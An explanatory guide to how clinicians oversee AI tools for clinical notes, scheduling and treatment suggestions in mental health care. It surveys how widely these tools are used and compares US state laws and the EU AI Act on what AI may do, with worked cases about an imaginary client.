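# Human oversight of AI tools for clinical notes, scheduling and counseling strategy

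## The tools clinicians use and what oversight of them means

Therapists, counselors, psychologists, social workers and psychiatrists use artificial intelligence (AI) to book appointments, draft clinical notes and suggest what to try next with a client. Human oversight means that a licensed professional reviews what the software produces, changes or rejects it where needed, and is responsible for the result. Several US states wrote a version of this duty into law in 2025 and 2026. In practice, the duty varies by tool, because tools for booking, note-drafting and treatment ideas use different information and their mistakes affect different people.

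### One client's week

Daniel, an imaginary client, sees a counselor in private practice for panic attacks. On Monday he writes to the practice to move his Thursday session. A scheduling assistant uses his message, his contact details and the counselor's calendar to give him a new time and later text him a reminder. Daniel acts on both, and the counselor may never see either. A California bill, analyzed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 903* (2026), calls this administrative support, a term that covers scheduling, reminders, billing, insurance claims and messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice. But if Daniel asks for an earlier slot because the attacks are getting worse, his message is no longer only about logistics. It contains clinical information, and a program that ranks his request by urgency is doing triage.

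During a session, an AI scribe records or listens to the conversation and drafts the clinical note from it. According to NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* (2026), one such product, Berries, records the session, transcribes it and generates a draft that the therapist can edit, discard or save to the medical record. The company's co-chief executive told NPR that the system deletes the audio immediately and keeps the transcript. The counselor can therefore check the draft against her memory and a transcript made by the same software, but if the two disagree, she has no recording to consult. She acts on the draft by signing it. Other people then act on it too, perhaps an insurer or a colleague covering her vacation, and she does so again three weeks later, when she has forgotten the details. Companies generally charge $19 to $99 a month for these tools, so a solo practitioner can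 afford one without having an IT department to vet it.

Clinicians who like AI scribes tend to say the tools help them pay attention to clients. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* (Johnson, 2026) reports interviews with 12 professionals, six of whom described AI note-taking, transcription or case-note generation. One said it was easier to focus on the client without having to hold every detail in mind. Interviewees also reported drafts that added, dropped or distorted parts of a session.

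On Friday, the counselor cannot tell why Daniel has stopped doing the exercises they agreed on. She types a summary of the case into a language model, a program that generates text in reply to a written prompt, and asks what she might try. The model returns some possible explanations and a few techniques. She decides what to do with them, and her decision affects Daniel. Software that gives a prediction, classification or recommendation to a clinician who makes the decision is usually called clinical decision support, though many clinicians get theirs from a general chatbot. One of Johnson's interviewees described the routine for complex cases: "I'll just put it into chat GPT, and see what it comes up with." Another said the provisional diagnoses sometimes matched their own suspicions and sometimes included one they had not considered.

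A counselor can check a note against what happened in the session because she was there, but she has no comparable record for checking a suggestion. She has to judge it from her training and what she knows of Daniel. The model's suggestion is based only on her summary, so if she left out that Daniel started a new medication last month, the suggestion won't take it into account and may still read convincingly.

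### How many clinicians use them

The American Psychiatric Association surveyed more than 2,000 practicing members in the United States and Canada in January 2026. Its April release, *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), reported that 26% used AI for note-taking and 16% for administrative work. In June the association corrected these figures to 20% and 12% on its summary page, *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026), which also reports that 40% of respondents had not used AI in practice. The California committee's analysis, dated 1 July, still gives the old figure for note-taking, over a quarter of surveyed psychiatrists.

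The best-known figure for AI use among doctors in general also includes some who didn't report using it themselves. In *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), the American Medical Association announced that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. In the full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% named at least one use of their own, and the other 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The figure for use is therefore 72%, up from 48% in 2024. Only about 8% of respondents worked in psychiatry or behavioral health, so the survey mostly describes other areas of medicine.

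The National Register of Health Service Psychologists surveyed 528 people, most of them licensed US psychologists, in October 2025 and found that 56.9% had used AI for work in the previous six months (*Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice*, 2025). *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) surveyed professionals in several countries. According to ICT&health's *Half of psychotherapists use chatbots not built for therapy* (2026), it covered 766 people in 30 countries, 54.6% of whom used generative AI in their practice. In Sweden, *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) found that 30.5% used generative AI professionally every day or every week, most commonly to look up and check information. The American Counseling Association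 polled more than 770 US counselors, but its announcement, *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026), reports their opinions of AI and not how many use it themselves.

Four of these surveys, together with Johnson's questionnaire to 278 Australian clinicians, separate paperwork from clinical thinking to some degree:

| Survey | Notes and paperwork | Diagnosis and treatment |
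|---|---|---|
| American Psychiatric Association | 20% take clinical notes with AI | No figure |
| American Medical Association | 28% document billing codes, charts or visit notes | 17% use assistive diagnosis |
| National Register of Health Service Psychologists | 31.6% of users write session notes (about 18% of all respondents) | 21.1% of users generate recommendations (about 12% of all) |
| ICT&health, on the 30-country survey | 41.4% of users do administrative tasks (about 23% of all) | 41.9% of users plan treatment (about 23% of all) |
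| Johnson | 51% transcribe sessions at least weekly | 29% plan treatment at least weekly |

Johnson's percentages are probably too high for the profession as a whole, because the team recruited through posters, social media and professional contacts, and respondents averaged 36 years of age, compared with 55 in the National Register's sample. Without Johnson's survey, the estimated share of US psychiatrists and psychologists who write notes with AI is about a fifth. The share who use AI for treatment decisions is less certain, partly because asking about "generating recommendations" is different from asking about "treatment planning". Still, this use is common enough that a clinic that regulates only its AI scribe misses a good part of what its staff do with AI. Nearly 85% of the AI users in the 30-country survey relied on ChatGPT, a consumer product.

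The National Register also asked users about review, and 96.6% reported that they review or edit AI-generated content before official use. This is somewhat reassuring, but a psychologist who compares each line of a note with the transcript and one who only skims the note would both truthfully answer yes.

### What makes oversight meaningful

Oversight is meaningful when the person doing it could reach a different result from the tool's. That requires information, competence, time and authority, and having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another.

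Information means something the clinician can check the output against. Suppose a counselor opens an AI scribe's draft note on Monday for a session she held on Friday, and finds a line saying the client denied suicidal thoughts. The scribe kept no audio or transcript, and she can't remember whether she asked, so she can sign the line or delete it but has no way to verify it.

Competent oversight requires clinical skill first. A trainee asks a language model how to help a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who asks his wife twenty times a day whether the door is locked. The model recommends that she calmly reassure him each time. The trainee reads this carefully and approves it because she has not yet learned that reassurance tends to keep the compulsion going. Clinicians also need to know how the tool fails, but few have been taught this. ICT&health reports that 18.3% of respondents in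 the 30-country survey had received formal training. In Johnson's survey, respondents who doubted their ability to judge AI outputs had about a quarter of the odds of using AI daily in client-facing tasks. Perhaps those who are unsure hold back, which would be healthy. It is equally possible that regular use makes clinicians more confident without necessarily making them better at spotting bad answers.

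The business case for these tools puts more pressure on time than on any other condition for oversight. A therapist who signs eight draft notes in ten minutes at the end of the day spends an average of 75 seconds on each, enough to catch a wrong name but not much else. Psychologists in the National Register's survey who used AI reported saving a median of two hours a week, and careful review reduces that saving. A practice that fills the freed hours with more clients can't use them for review.

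A reviewer's lack of authority is harder to notice. For example, a clinic's software assigns a new client to a self-guided program. The counselor thinks he needs weekly sessions, but only the operations manager can change the assignment, and the manager's own target is a shorter waiting list. The counselor records her disagreement, and the client goes into the program. The records show that a professional reviewed the decision, although she had no power to change it.

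The academic literature divides the requirements for oversight somewhat differently. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power is close to authority, and access to the facts requires both information and the competence to interpret it. They don't list time separately, though a hurried or exhausted reviewer will struggle to meet most of these requirements. Fitting intentions are an addition, since a therapist can have the transcript, the training, a free hour and full control of the record, and still sign whatever the tool produces because she no longer expects to find errors.

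The European Union's AI Act has a similar list of requirements. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Article 26 requires the organization that deploys the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Time for oversight is covered only if "support" is read broadly.

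These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The category covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under EU product law, which include many medical devices. Software sold to guide diagnosis or treatment will often be high-risk. Appointment assistants and scribes that only transcribe and draft ordinarily will not be. A general chatbot that its maker never offered for clinical purposes will usually fall outside the category too, so Article 14 will usually not cover the tool that therapists consult most often. The article does not yet apply to anyone. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

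### Approving, monitoring and auditing

A well-equipped clinician still has to decide when to check the tool's work. She can approve each output before it enters the record or reaches the client. She can monitor the tool as it runs, with the power to step in. Or she can audit a log or sample afterwards and correct whatever produced the errors. Colorado's HB26-1195, in force since 12 August 2026, uses two of these approaches. Digital Health Insights reports in *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026) that a professional must approve AI-generated treatment plans and must take part in real time whenever an AI system communicates therapeutically with a client.

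Where no statute specifies the oversight required, it should depend on how much harm an error can do and whether anyone can undo it. If the assistant books Daniel for the wrong hour, someone can apologize and find another slot, so a weekly check of the booking log is enough. If the scribe leaves out that he mentioned wanting to die, a colleague may rely on the note before the counselor corrects it, so she has to check it before she signs. She also has to review a suggested change of treatment before acting on it, because no one can undo six weeks of an approach that made Daniel worse.

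Sorting by type of tool gives roughly the same answers, but not always. An appointment reminder is one of the simplest things AI produces, but if it goes to a phone that a client shares with a violent partner, it can reveal that she is in therapy, and no later correction can undo that. It is sensible for a person to approve the wording and the phone number once, before the first message is sent, and then let the software send routine reminders.

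Approving everything may be less safe than it seems, because each approval draws on the same limited attention. One of Johnson's interviewees described needing the half hour between clients to decompress and losing it to case notes. A counselor who must also approve forty reminders a day will learn to approve them without reading, and she is likely to start doing the same with notes. Auditing remains useful even when she approves every output. If she repeatedly overlooks the same kind of omission, she won't see the pattern in any single note, but she might see it by comparing twenty old notes with their transcripts.

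## Deciding whether a use assists the clinician or replaces one

Before a counselor works out how often to check a tool, she has to know whether the law lets her use it for that job. Illinois and Nevada passed laws on AI in mental health care in 2025, and five more states followed in 2026, by the count in Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Most of these laws allow AI that helps a licensed professional and forbid AI that does the professional's work, but legislators drew the line in different places. Five questions, asked in this order, sort most uses:

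1. Does the tool communicate with the client? If not, skip to the question about decisions.
2. Is the communication therapeutic? A message that handles only logistics is administrative support. If the message is meant to treat or comfort the client, some states forbid software to send it and others attach conditions.
3. Does the output settle a therapeutic decision, such as a diagnosis or a change of treatment? If so, the tool has taken over a decision that belongs to a professional.
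4. Does a professional approve the output before it takes effect? Draft treatment plans usually depend on this.
5. Does the law bar the use even with approval? Ask this about every use, because a tool can stay away from both clients and decisions and still be illegal.

Each use should be judged separately, since one product may have several uses. An AI scribe might transcribe Daniel's session, draft the note, propose a treatment plan and rate his mood. In Illinois, his counselor may use the transcript and draft note if he consents, and the plan once she has approved it, but she may not let the scribe rate his mood at all.

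### When a message becomes therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054) defines the categories that several later bills reuse almost word for word. Administrative support covers the same logistical tasks as in California's SB 903. Supplementary support is other help to the clinician, such as preparing therapy notes, analyzing anonymized data to track progress, and finding referrals, as long as it involves no therapeutic communication. Therapeutic communication is any interaction in a clinical or professional setting meant to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental, emotional or behavioral health concerns. Licensed professionals may use AI for both kinds of support if they take full responsibility for its output, but they may not let it interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication.

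That last category is broader than it sounds, because the act's examples include emotional support, reassurance and empathy in response to distress. Suppose Daniel writes that he needs an earlier slot because the attacks are getting worse, and the scheduling assistant replies, "That sounds exhausting, and you're right to reach out. I can offer Tuesday at 10." The appointment offer is logistics, but telling him he is right to reach out is reassurance, which a language model may well add without anyone at the practice asking it to. A clinic in Illinois would be wise to limit the assistant to fixed wording and pass any message that mentions symptoms to a person.

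The Illinois definition of administrative support also conflicts with its own examples. It covers only tasks that "do not involve communication", which, read literally, would exclude the reminders and general client messages it lists as examples. A clinic can probably rely on the examples anyway because they are so specific. Illinois presumably meant "therapeutic communication", the phrase Colorado and Rhode Island lawmakers used in the same place.

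Colorado's HB26-1195, *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), does not count general wellness education as therapeutic communication, so a newsletter about sleep habits that goes to every client would be acceptable. The same advice would be harder to defend if software sent it to a client because he had reported insomnia, since it would then address his specific concern.

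Colorado also lets AI take part in therapeutic communication if the clinician, the client and the system interact in real time. A counselor could put a chatbot on a shared screen, have it play a rude shop assistant while Daniel practices staying put, and step in if the conversation goes wrong. She could not let him do the exercise alone at night and read the transcript the next morning, because the act expressly excludes review after the interaction. The exclusion makes sense clinically, since by then he would already have read any harmful reply. Watching a live conversation on a dashboard without joining in probably doesn't qualify either, because the definition of a synchronous interaction requires "active participation between the client" and the clinician.

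The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) is much looser. It allows AI to communicate therapeutically with a client within an established treatment relationship, without the clinician present, if the client consents. The clinician remains responsible for clinical judgment and for "reasonable therapeutic oversight of the patient's use of the system", but not for outputs that the vendor controls, whereas in Illinois she would be responsible for every output. The Rhode Island act doesn't define reasonable oversight, so a counselor can't tell whether she must read every conversation, read a sample, or just ask the client how it went.

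### Who makes the decision

A tool can replace a clinician without contacting a client. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines a therapeutic decision as the final clinical determination about a diagnosis or about selecting, changing or ending treatment. Illinois and Rhode Island bar AI from making "independent therapeutic decisions" but don't define "independent" or "therapeutic decision".

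A useful test is what happens if the clinician does nothing. Suppose software recommends that Daniel start exposure exercises, in which a person deliberately faces the sensations he fears. If his plan stays the same until his counselor changes it, the software has made a suggestion. But if the plan in his record changes overnight and she has a week to object, the software has made the decision, and her not objecting doesn't count as approval.

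Illinois and Colorado allow AI to generate therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans if a professional reviews and approves them. The sensible reading of both acts is that approval must come before anyone uses the plan, because the literal wording requires approval before the software generates it, which is impossible. Neither act defines review or approval, so a counselor who clicks "accept" after a glance may technically comply without providing any of the oversight the legislators wanted.

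Under Rhode Island's act, AI may not "determine" recommendations or treatment plans, though it may apparently draft them. The act has no separate approval step for plans, but if software drafts a plan and no one approves it before the client starts, it is hard to say that anyone else determined it.

California's governor vetoed SB 903, the bill whose definition of administrative support appears above, but AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes a duty to preserve clinicians' independent judgment. Such a duty would matter in a clinic like the one described earlier, where the counselor could not change the software's assignment.

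Nevada has the strictest rule. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), a provider may not use AI "in connection with providing professional mental and behavioral health care directly to a patient", except for administrative support. The statute has no supplementary category, and a provider can't make an AI-generated treatment plan lawful by approving it. Whether she may ask a language model for ideas between sessions depends on how one reads the quoted phrase. Her conversation with the model isn't directly with a patient, which suggests that it is allowed. But it helps her plan care that she provides directly to a patient, and "in connection with" is broad, so a cautious counselor would assume that the ban covers it.

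Nevada's law probably allows AI to draft session notes. Its examples of administrative support include organizing, tracking and managing session notes, but do not mention writing them. However, the provider must independently review the accuracy of anything that AI has "compiled, summarized, analyzed or generated" for billing or session notes. Legislators would be unlikely to require a review of generated notes if they had meant to forbid AI from drafting them.

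### Emotion detection and the limits of approval

Illinois also forbids licensed professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". The state allows AI-generated treatment plans once a professional approves them, but it makes no such exception for emotion detection. Colorado, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont have not expressly banned it.

Some uses plainly fall under the ban, such as a camera that watches Daniel's face and labels him frightened. Ordinary notes are harder to classify because many include a mental status section, which describes the client's mood, manner and thinking. If Daniel says he was terrified on the bus and the scribe writes that he reported terror, it has recorded his words, but if it writes "mood anxious, affect constricted" because of how he sounded, it has inferred a mental state. The counselor can't undo that inference by correcting the wording afterwards.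 An Illinois counselor should probably turn off the mental status section in the scribe's template and write it herself.

Software that adds up a client's answers on a depression scale is doing arithmetic, and it would be odd to call that detecting a mental state. The description fits better when a program predicts depression from how often a client cancels and how slowly they speak. Colorado's lawmakers addressed part of this issue by listing mood rating scales, intake questionnaires and sleep tracking as supplementary support.

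The ban may also cover tools that could prevent harm. A program that infers suicidal intent from a flat voice and talk of giving things away is detecting a mental state, although its warning might lead the counselor to ask about something she had missed, and the act has no exception for safety. A program that searches a transcript for the words "I want to die" and shows them to the counselor is arguably only finding text. Legislators might reasonably doubt that software can read emotions reliably, but requiring a clinician to verify each reading would have addressed that doubt while still allowing the warnings.

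### How Vermont's bill changed

Vermont's legislators considered banning emotion detection too. The document containing the final text of H.816 also includes two earlier drafts, which were considerably stricter. As introduced, the bill would have barred professionals from using AI to make therapeutic decisions, interact directly with clients, write treatment plans or detect a client's emotions or mental state, even with approval. A counselor could not have asked a model for a first draft of a plan, even if she intended to rewrite every line.

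The revised draft instead barred AI from independently making therapeutic decisions, diagnosing, determining treatment or generating treatment plans. Risk scores and other clinical decision support did not count as therapeutic decisions if a licensed professional supervised their use. The draft also described approval more clearly than any of the other texts. For documentation and other permitted uses, the professional "reviews, modifies where necessary, and approves the final product".

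The enacted version, Act 156, dropped the list of forbidden uses for clinicians and the categories of support. It bars a corporation or other entity from offering mental health services to the public unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. Professionals may use AI tools that comply with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on health privacy, if they review and approve "any mental health services". Under that wording, emotion analysis is probably lawful in Vermont if a professional reviews it.

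The shorter text left a gap. Act 156 makes it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to engage in "the prohibited use of artificial intelligence" under the new section, but the section's only express prohibition applies to corporations and entities. An unincorporated solo counselor who lets a chatbot treat her clients and never looks at what it tells them would not meet the condition for permitted use, and a licensing authority would probably consider that enough to discipline her. Her lawyer could argue that the section's prohibition does not apply to her. Legislators may still resolve this, since the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council must send them recommendations on AI use by mental health professionals by 15 January 2027.

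### Whom the rules cover and who enforces them

Psychiatrists have to check whether a law applies to them. Illinois excludes physicians from its list of licensed professionals, so its limits on AI use appear to bind psychiatric nurses but not psychiatrists. The same act allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public, so read literally, it would also stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy. Legislators can't have wanted that, but they didn't write an exception.

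Nevada and Vermont explicitly cover psychiatrists. Colorado's rules apply to anyone who may lawfully provide psychotherapy in the state, which would include psychiatrists. But the disciplinary clause covers only people with credentials under the state's article on mental health professions, and physicians are licensed under a different article.

The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 13 April as LD 2082, put the state's rules into its licensing laws by adding seven sections to the title on licensed professions. One section has the number that the Maine Department of Professional and Financial Regulation had suggested on behalf of the medical licensing board, so physicians there appear to be covered. According to the law firm Orrick's tracker, the enacted version has three of Illinois's four prohibitions and omits the one on emotions.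 The act is now in force. Orrick gives its effective date as 14 July, while the Maine Hospital Association (2026) gives 29 July for all the session's non-emergency laws.

Utah's HB 452, from 2025, regulates companies that supply mental health chatbots. It doesn't regulate clinicians' own use of AI, so it doesn't cover whether a Utah counselor may ask a model for a treatment plan. Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025) mentions the Utah law only in passing, as one of several state efforts to regulate chatbots.

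| State and law | Allowed | Needs a professional's review or approval | Barred | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0054 | Administrative and supplementary support | Treatment plans, recommendations, analysis of progress data | Independent therapeutic decisions, direct therapeutic communication, detecting emotions or mental states | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, up to $10,000 per violation |
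| Colorado, HB26-1195 | Administrative and supplementary support, therapeutic communication with the clinician taking part live | All support outputs, treatment plans, recommendations | Therapeutic communication without a clinician taking part live | Licensing boards, with consumer protection law for misleading claims about AI |
| Vermont, Act 156 | HIPAA-compliant tools, and federally authorized medical software that a professional prescribes or recommends | Any mental health services | Companies offering services that no professional provides, outside approved studies | Attorney General, private lawsuits, licensing authorities |
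| Nevada, AB 406 | Administrative support, including managing session notes | Accuracy of AI output for billing and session notes | Other AI use in connection with direct care, and AI systems specifically programmed to provide care | Licensing boards for clinicians, up to $15,000 per violation for AI companies |
| Maine, LD 2082, as Orrick summarizes it | Administrative and supplementary support | Treatment plans, recommendations | Independent therapeutic decisions, therapeutic communication | Unfair trade practices law, licensing boards |
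| Rhode Island, S 2197 | Administrative and supplementary support, therapeutic communication in an established relationship with consent | Analysis of progress data, with "reasonable" oversight of the client's use | Independent therapeutic decisions, AI that determines recommendations or treatment plans | Executive Office of Health and Human Services investigates |
| Utah, HB 452 | Mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI | No rule for clinicians | Selling or sharing users' identifiable health information, with exceptions | Division of Consumer Protection, up to $2,500 per violation |

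The penalties vary more than the prohibitions do. In Illinois, the department sets the fine after a hearing, based on the harm and the circumstances, and it can fine individual counselors as well as companies. Nevada's $15,000 penalty applies only to AI companies and people who falsely present themselves as qualified. A licensed clinician who misuses AI there can face discipline from her licensing board. Rhode Island can investigate any violation, but its act sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality, so it specifies none for a counselor who illegally lets software determine a treatment plan.

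### Six cases

**A draft treatment plan.** Daniel's counselor gives a model her summary of his case, asks for a twelve-session plan, rewrites half of it and signs it. The model has not communicated with him, and nothing changes in his care until she approves the plan. Illinois and Colorado allow this. Vermont does too if the tool complies with HIPAA, which ordinary consumer chatbot accounts usually don't. Rhode Island should allow it, because she, not the software, determined the plan. In Nevada, she would be allowed to do this only if the board read "directly to a patient" generously. Under the strict reading, her careful editing wouldn't help her.

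Some software uses the transcript of each session to give the client's language a sentiment score, from positive to negative, and plots the result. The only reason to look at the chart is to learn how the client feels, so in Illinois the counselor should treat the score as emotion detection and turn it off, even if the vendor argues that it measures only words. The Illinois act permits analysis of anonymized data to track client progress, but that offers little support for a chart with one client's name on it. Colorado's equivalent clause omits "anonymized", so the score qualifies there as progress tracking that a clinician must review. Nevada permits data analysis for operational purposes, which don't include tracking a client's mood.

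Suppose a practice's software texts Daniel, a client, "See you Thursday at 4. If panic starts, try breathing out for longer than you breathe in." The appointment time is administrative support, but the tip is therapeutic advice. In Illinois, including the tip means the message no longer counts as administrative support, and the software may not send it on its own. If the counselor wrote the tip for Daniel herself and the software only delivered it at a set time, she would have a good argument that the communication was hers.

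In Colorado, the same tip might count as general wellness education if every client gets it. If the software picks it for Daniel because he has panic attacks, it addresses a specific concern without a clinician taking part live. Colorado exempts breathing exercises and other wellness tools that don't diagnose or treat a disorder and that clearly disclose they are no substitute for clinical care, but few practices will want that disclaimer in an appointment reminder. Rhode Island would allow the tip with Daniel's consent. Removing the tip is easier than working out which of these rules applies.

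**A reply to a distressed client.** On Sunday night, Daniel writes that he has had his worst panic attack yet. Software drafts a reply, and on Monday morning his counselor reads it, changes the advice and sends it. Under Illinois and Colorado law, the counselor, not the software, has interacted with Daniel. She also approved any therapeutic recommendations before he saw them. Both states would prohibit the software from sending the reply on Sunday for her to read on Monday. Nevada may prohibit even a reply she reviews first, because advice to a patient about his panic is hard to separate from his care. The statutes don't address a counselor who approves replies without reading them, so that she technically sends each one but Daniel is in effect talking to the software.

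A clinic's program automatically moves clients from weekly therapy to a self-guided course once their questionnaire scores have stayed low for three weeks. Vermont defines ending or changing treatment as a therapeutic decision, and in Illinois the program would be making that decision independently. In Colorado it would be acting on a treatment recommendation that no one had approved. The clinic can fix this by having the program propose the change and wait for the counselor's decision.

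It is less clear whether these laws apply to such a program. Colorado and Vermont define AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A model that predicts which clients will stay well fits that definition, but a fixed rule typed into a spreadsheet, such as "below 5 for three weeks, end weekly sessions", arguably doesn't. A clinic should have a clinician approve the change in both cases, because the client loses the same sessions.

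**A chatbot exercise between sessions.** The counselor assigns Daniel a chatbot that coaches him through a short bus ride, asks how it went and adjusts the next step. The Illinois act bars this use because she has let AI provide guidance meant to treat his panic. The act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and don't purport to offer therapy, but a tool is hard to call self-help once a counselor assigns it as part of treatment. Maine's prohibition, as Orrick describes it, also bars this use unless the chatbot is part of approved research or a federal health agency has authorized it.

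Colorado is the most confusing state for this case. The chatbot runs without a clinician present, which the rule on live participation forbids. But the act exempts "therapeutic homework" from all these requirements if the tool doesn't diagnose or treat mental health disorders and discloses that it can't replace clinical care. Homework that a therapist assigns for a disorder is normally part of treating it. A journaling prompt probably qualifies, but coaching through exposure to a feared situation probably doesn't. A separate exemption covers tools that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for delivering behavioral health interventions. It has the same condition, so it excludes any product cleared to treat a disorder.

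Rhode Island allows the exercise with consent, and its act doesn't apply to FDA-cleared tools. Vermont allows FDA-authorized software that a professional prescribes or recommends. For other chatbots, it requires the professional to review and approve "any mental health services", which could mean the whole assignment or every reply Daniel gets. Nevada bars companies from offering residents a system specifically programmed to provide what would be professional care if a person provided it. *AI regulation in Nevada*, NASW Nevada's guide for the state's social workers, gives chatbots posing as therapists as an example. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside that rule because nobody programmed it specifically for therapy, but the ban on using AI in direct care still applies to the counselor who assigns it.

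Daniel might also find the chatbot on his own and mention it in session. His counselor hasn't assigned it, so she hasn't used AI in his treatment. Rhode Island expressly lets her discuss the chatbot and advise him on using it, and makes her responsible for monitoring his safety and explaining the software's risks.

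## Choosing a tool, obtaining consent and assigning responsibility

A state may allow AI scribes, but Daniel's counselor still has to decide whether to use a particular one in his sessions. It makes sense to choose the product before writing the consent form, because she can't tell him what will happen to his words until she has read the vendor's contract.

Clients have already complained about clinicians who got these steps wrong. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes three complaints from the past year to the board, which licenses the state's counselors, family therapists and clinical social workers. According to the complaints, one therapist used AI to write notes after the client had declined, another accidentally pasted a client's identifying information into an AI tool, and a third used AI to guide the conversation during a session. The board's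 report of only "a few" complaints about AI is weak evidence that the problems are rare, since clients can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

### Questions for the vendor

Vendors may report accuracy as one percentage, which may reflect only how many words the software transcribed correctly. A transcript can be 98% correct and still omit the "not" in "I'm not safe at home." A counselor needs to know how often the finished notes contained fabrications (statements that nothing in the session supports) and how often they left out something clinically relevant. She should also ask who counted these errors and what kind of sessions they tested. Tests on short medical visits are a poor guide to performance in therapy, where a client may talk about work for forty minutes and mention on his way out that he has stopped taking his medication.

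Whose speech the vendor tested also matters. Software that does well with adults speaking English one at a time may do worse with a child, a client who stutters, or a family that switches between Spanish and English. In couples work, the software also has to tell the speakers apart. If one partner says "I'm afraid of what I might do" and the software attributes it to the other, the note is dangerous even though every word is transcribed correctly.

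California will require developers to supply some of this evidence. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, SB 503 will require developers of clinical decision support to give the organizations that use it a statement of intended uses and foreseeable risks. Developers must also document the training data and how well it represents different groups, the system's performance, and any evaluation for bias. Health care providers that use the system must monitor its effects and act on the problems they find.

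SB 503 probably covers an AI scribe that suggests diagnoses, but probably not one that only transcribes and drafts. A counselor in any state can still ask for the documents the law requires, and a vendor that has to write them for California has little reason to refuse.

Larger health organizations get similar advice. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published joint guidance in September 2025 that covers bias assessment, data protection, staff training and continued monitoring after purchase. In its 2025 guidance on ambient scribing, NHS England expects organizations to complete a clinical safety assessment and a data protection impact assessment before they start using a scribe. A solo practitioner has no safety officer to do this work, but she can at least ask two colleagues to act out a session that includes a medication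 dose, a symptom the "client" denies and a bitter joke about dying, then check how the draft note records them.

While she is looking at that draft, she should check whether she can trace each statement to the transcript. Some scribes let the clinician select a sentence in the note and see the passage it came from. Without that link, checking one doubtful line may mean searching fifty minutes of conversation, which she probably won't do at the end of a full day. She should also ask whether the vendor warns customers before changing the underlying model, because the product she tested in March may write quite different notes in June.

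### The contract and who may train on the data

If HIPAA applies to a practice, any vendor that handles identifiable health information for it is a "business associate", and the practice needs a written business associate agreement before sharing that information. The agreement must state what the vendor may do with the data, require safeguards and breach reports, and bind subcontractors to the same restrictions. It must also require the vendor to return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible.

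Ordinary consumer chatbot accounts usually come without such an agreement. Leaving out Daniel's name doesn't solve the problem if the summary still gives his employer, the date of his bus accident and his daughter's illness. The counselor also should not rely on the words "HIPAA compliant" on a website, since no federal agency certifies products as compliant and the phrase is the vendor's claim.

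HIPAA applies to providers who conduct certain transactions electronically, mainly insurance claims, so a counselor who takes only private payment may not be covered. She still has duties of confidentiality under state law and her profession's ethics code, and she would be wise to insist on terms equivalent to HIPAA's.

A clause in the agreement that allows the vendor to "de-identify data" deserves particular attention, because it can permit the vendor to train models on therapy sessions or sell the data to someone who will. HIPAA lets a vendor strip identifying details from client data if the agreement permits it, and once the vendor has done so properly, HIPAA no longer restricts what it does with the result. Therapy sessions are also unusually hard to anonymize, because a client's story may identify him without any name or date.

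The Illinois General Assembly made counselors responsible for a tool's "data use" as well as its output, so a vendor's training on client data is the counselor's problem too. California's vetoed SB 903 would have added little protection, because it barred companies from training on therapy data only "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law". Most of the protection therefore has to come from the contract with the vendor. The best contracts forbid training on client data altogether or permit it only when a client has separately agreed.

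### Progress notes, psychotherapy notes and recordings

HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, but the term covers only notes that a mental health professional writes to document or analyze the conversation in a session and keeps separate from the rest of the record. It excludes medication details, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and any summary of diagnosis, symptoms, functioning, treatment plan, prognosis or progress. Those belong in the progress note, which is part of the ordinary record.

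Daniel can generally obtain his progress notes, and his counselor may share them for treatment or payment without a special authorization. Other people usually need his written authorization to use or see her psychotherapy notes, and he has no right under HIPAA to see them himself.

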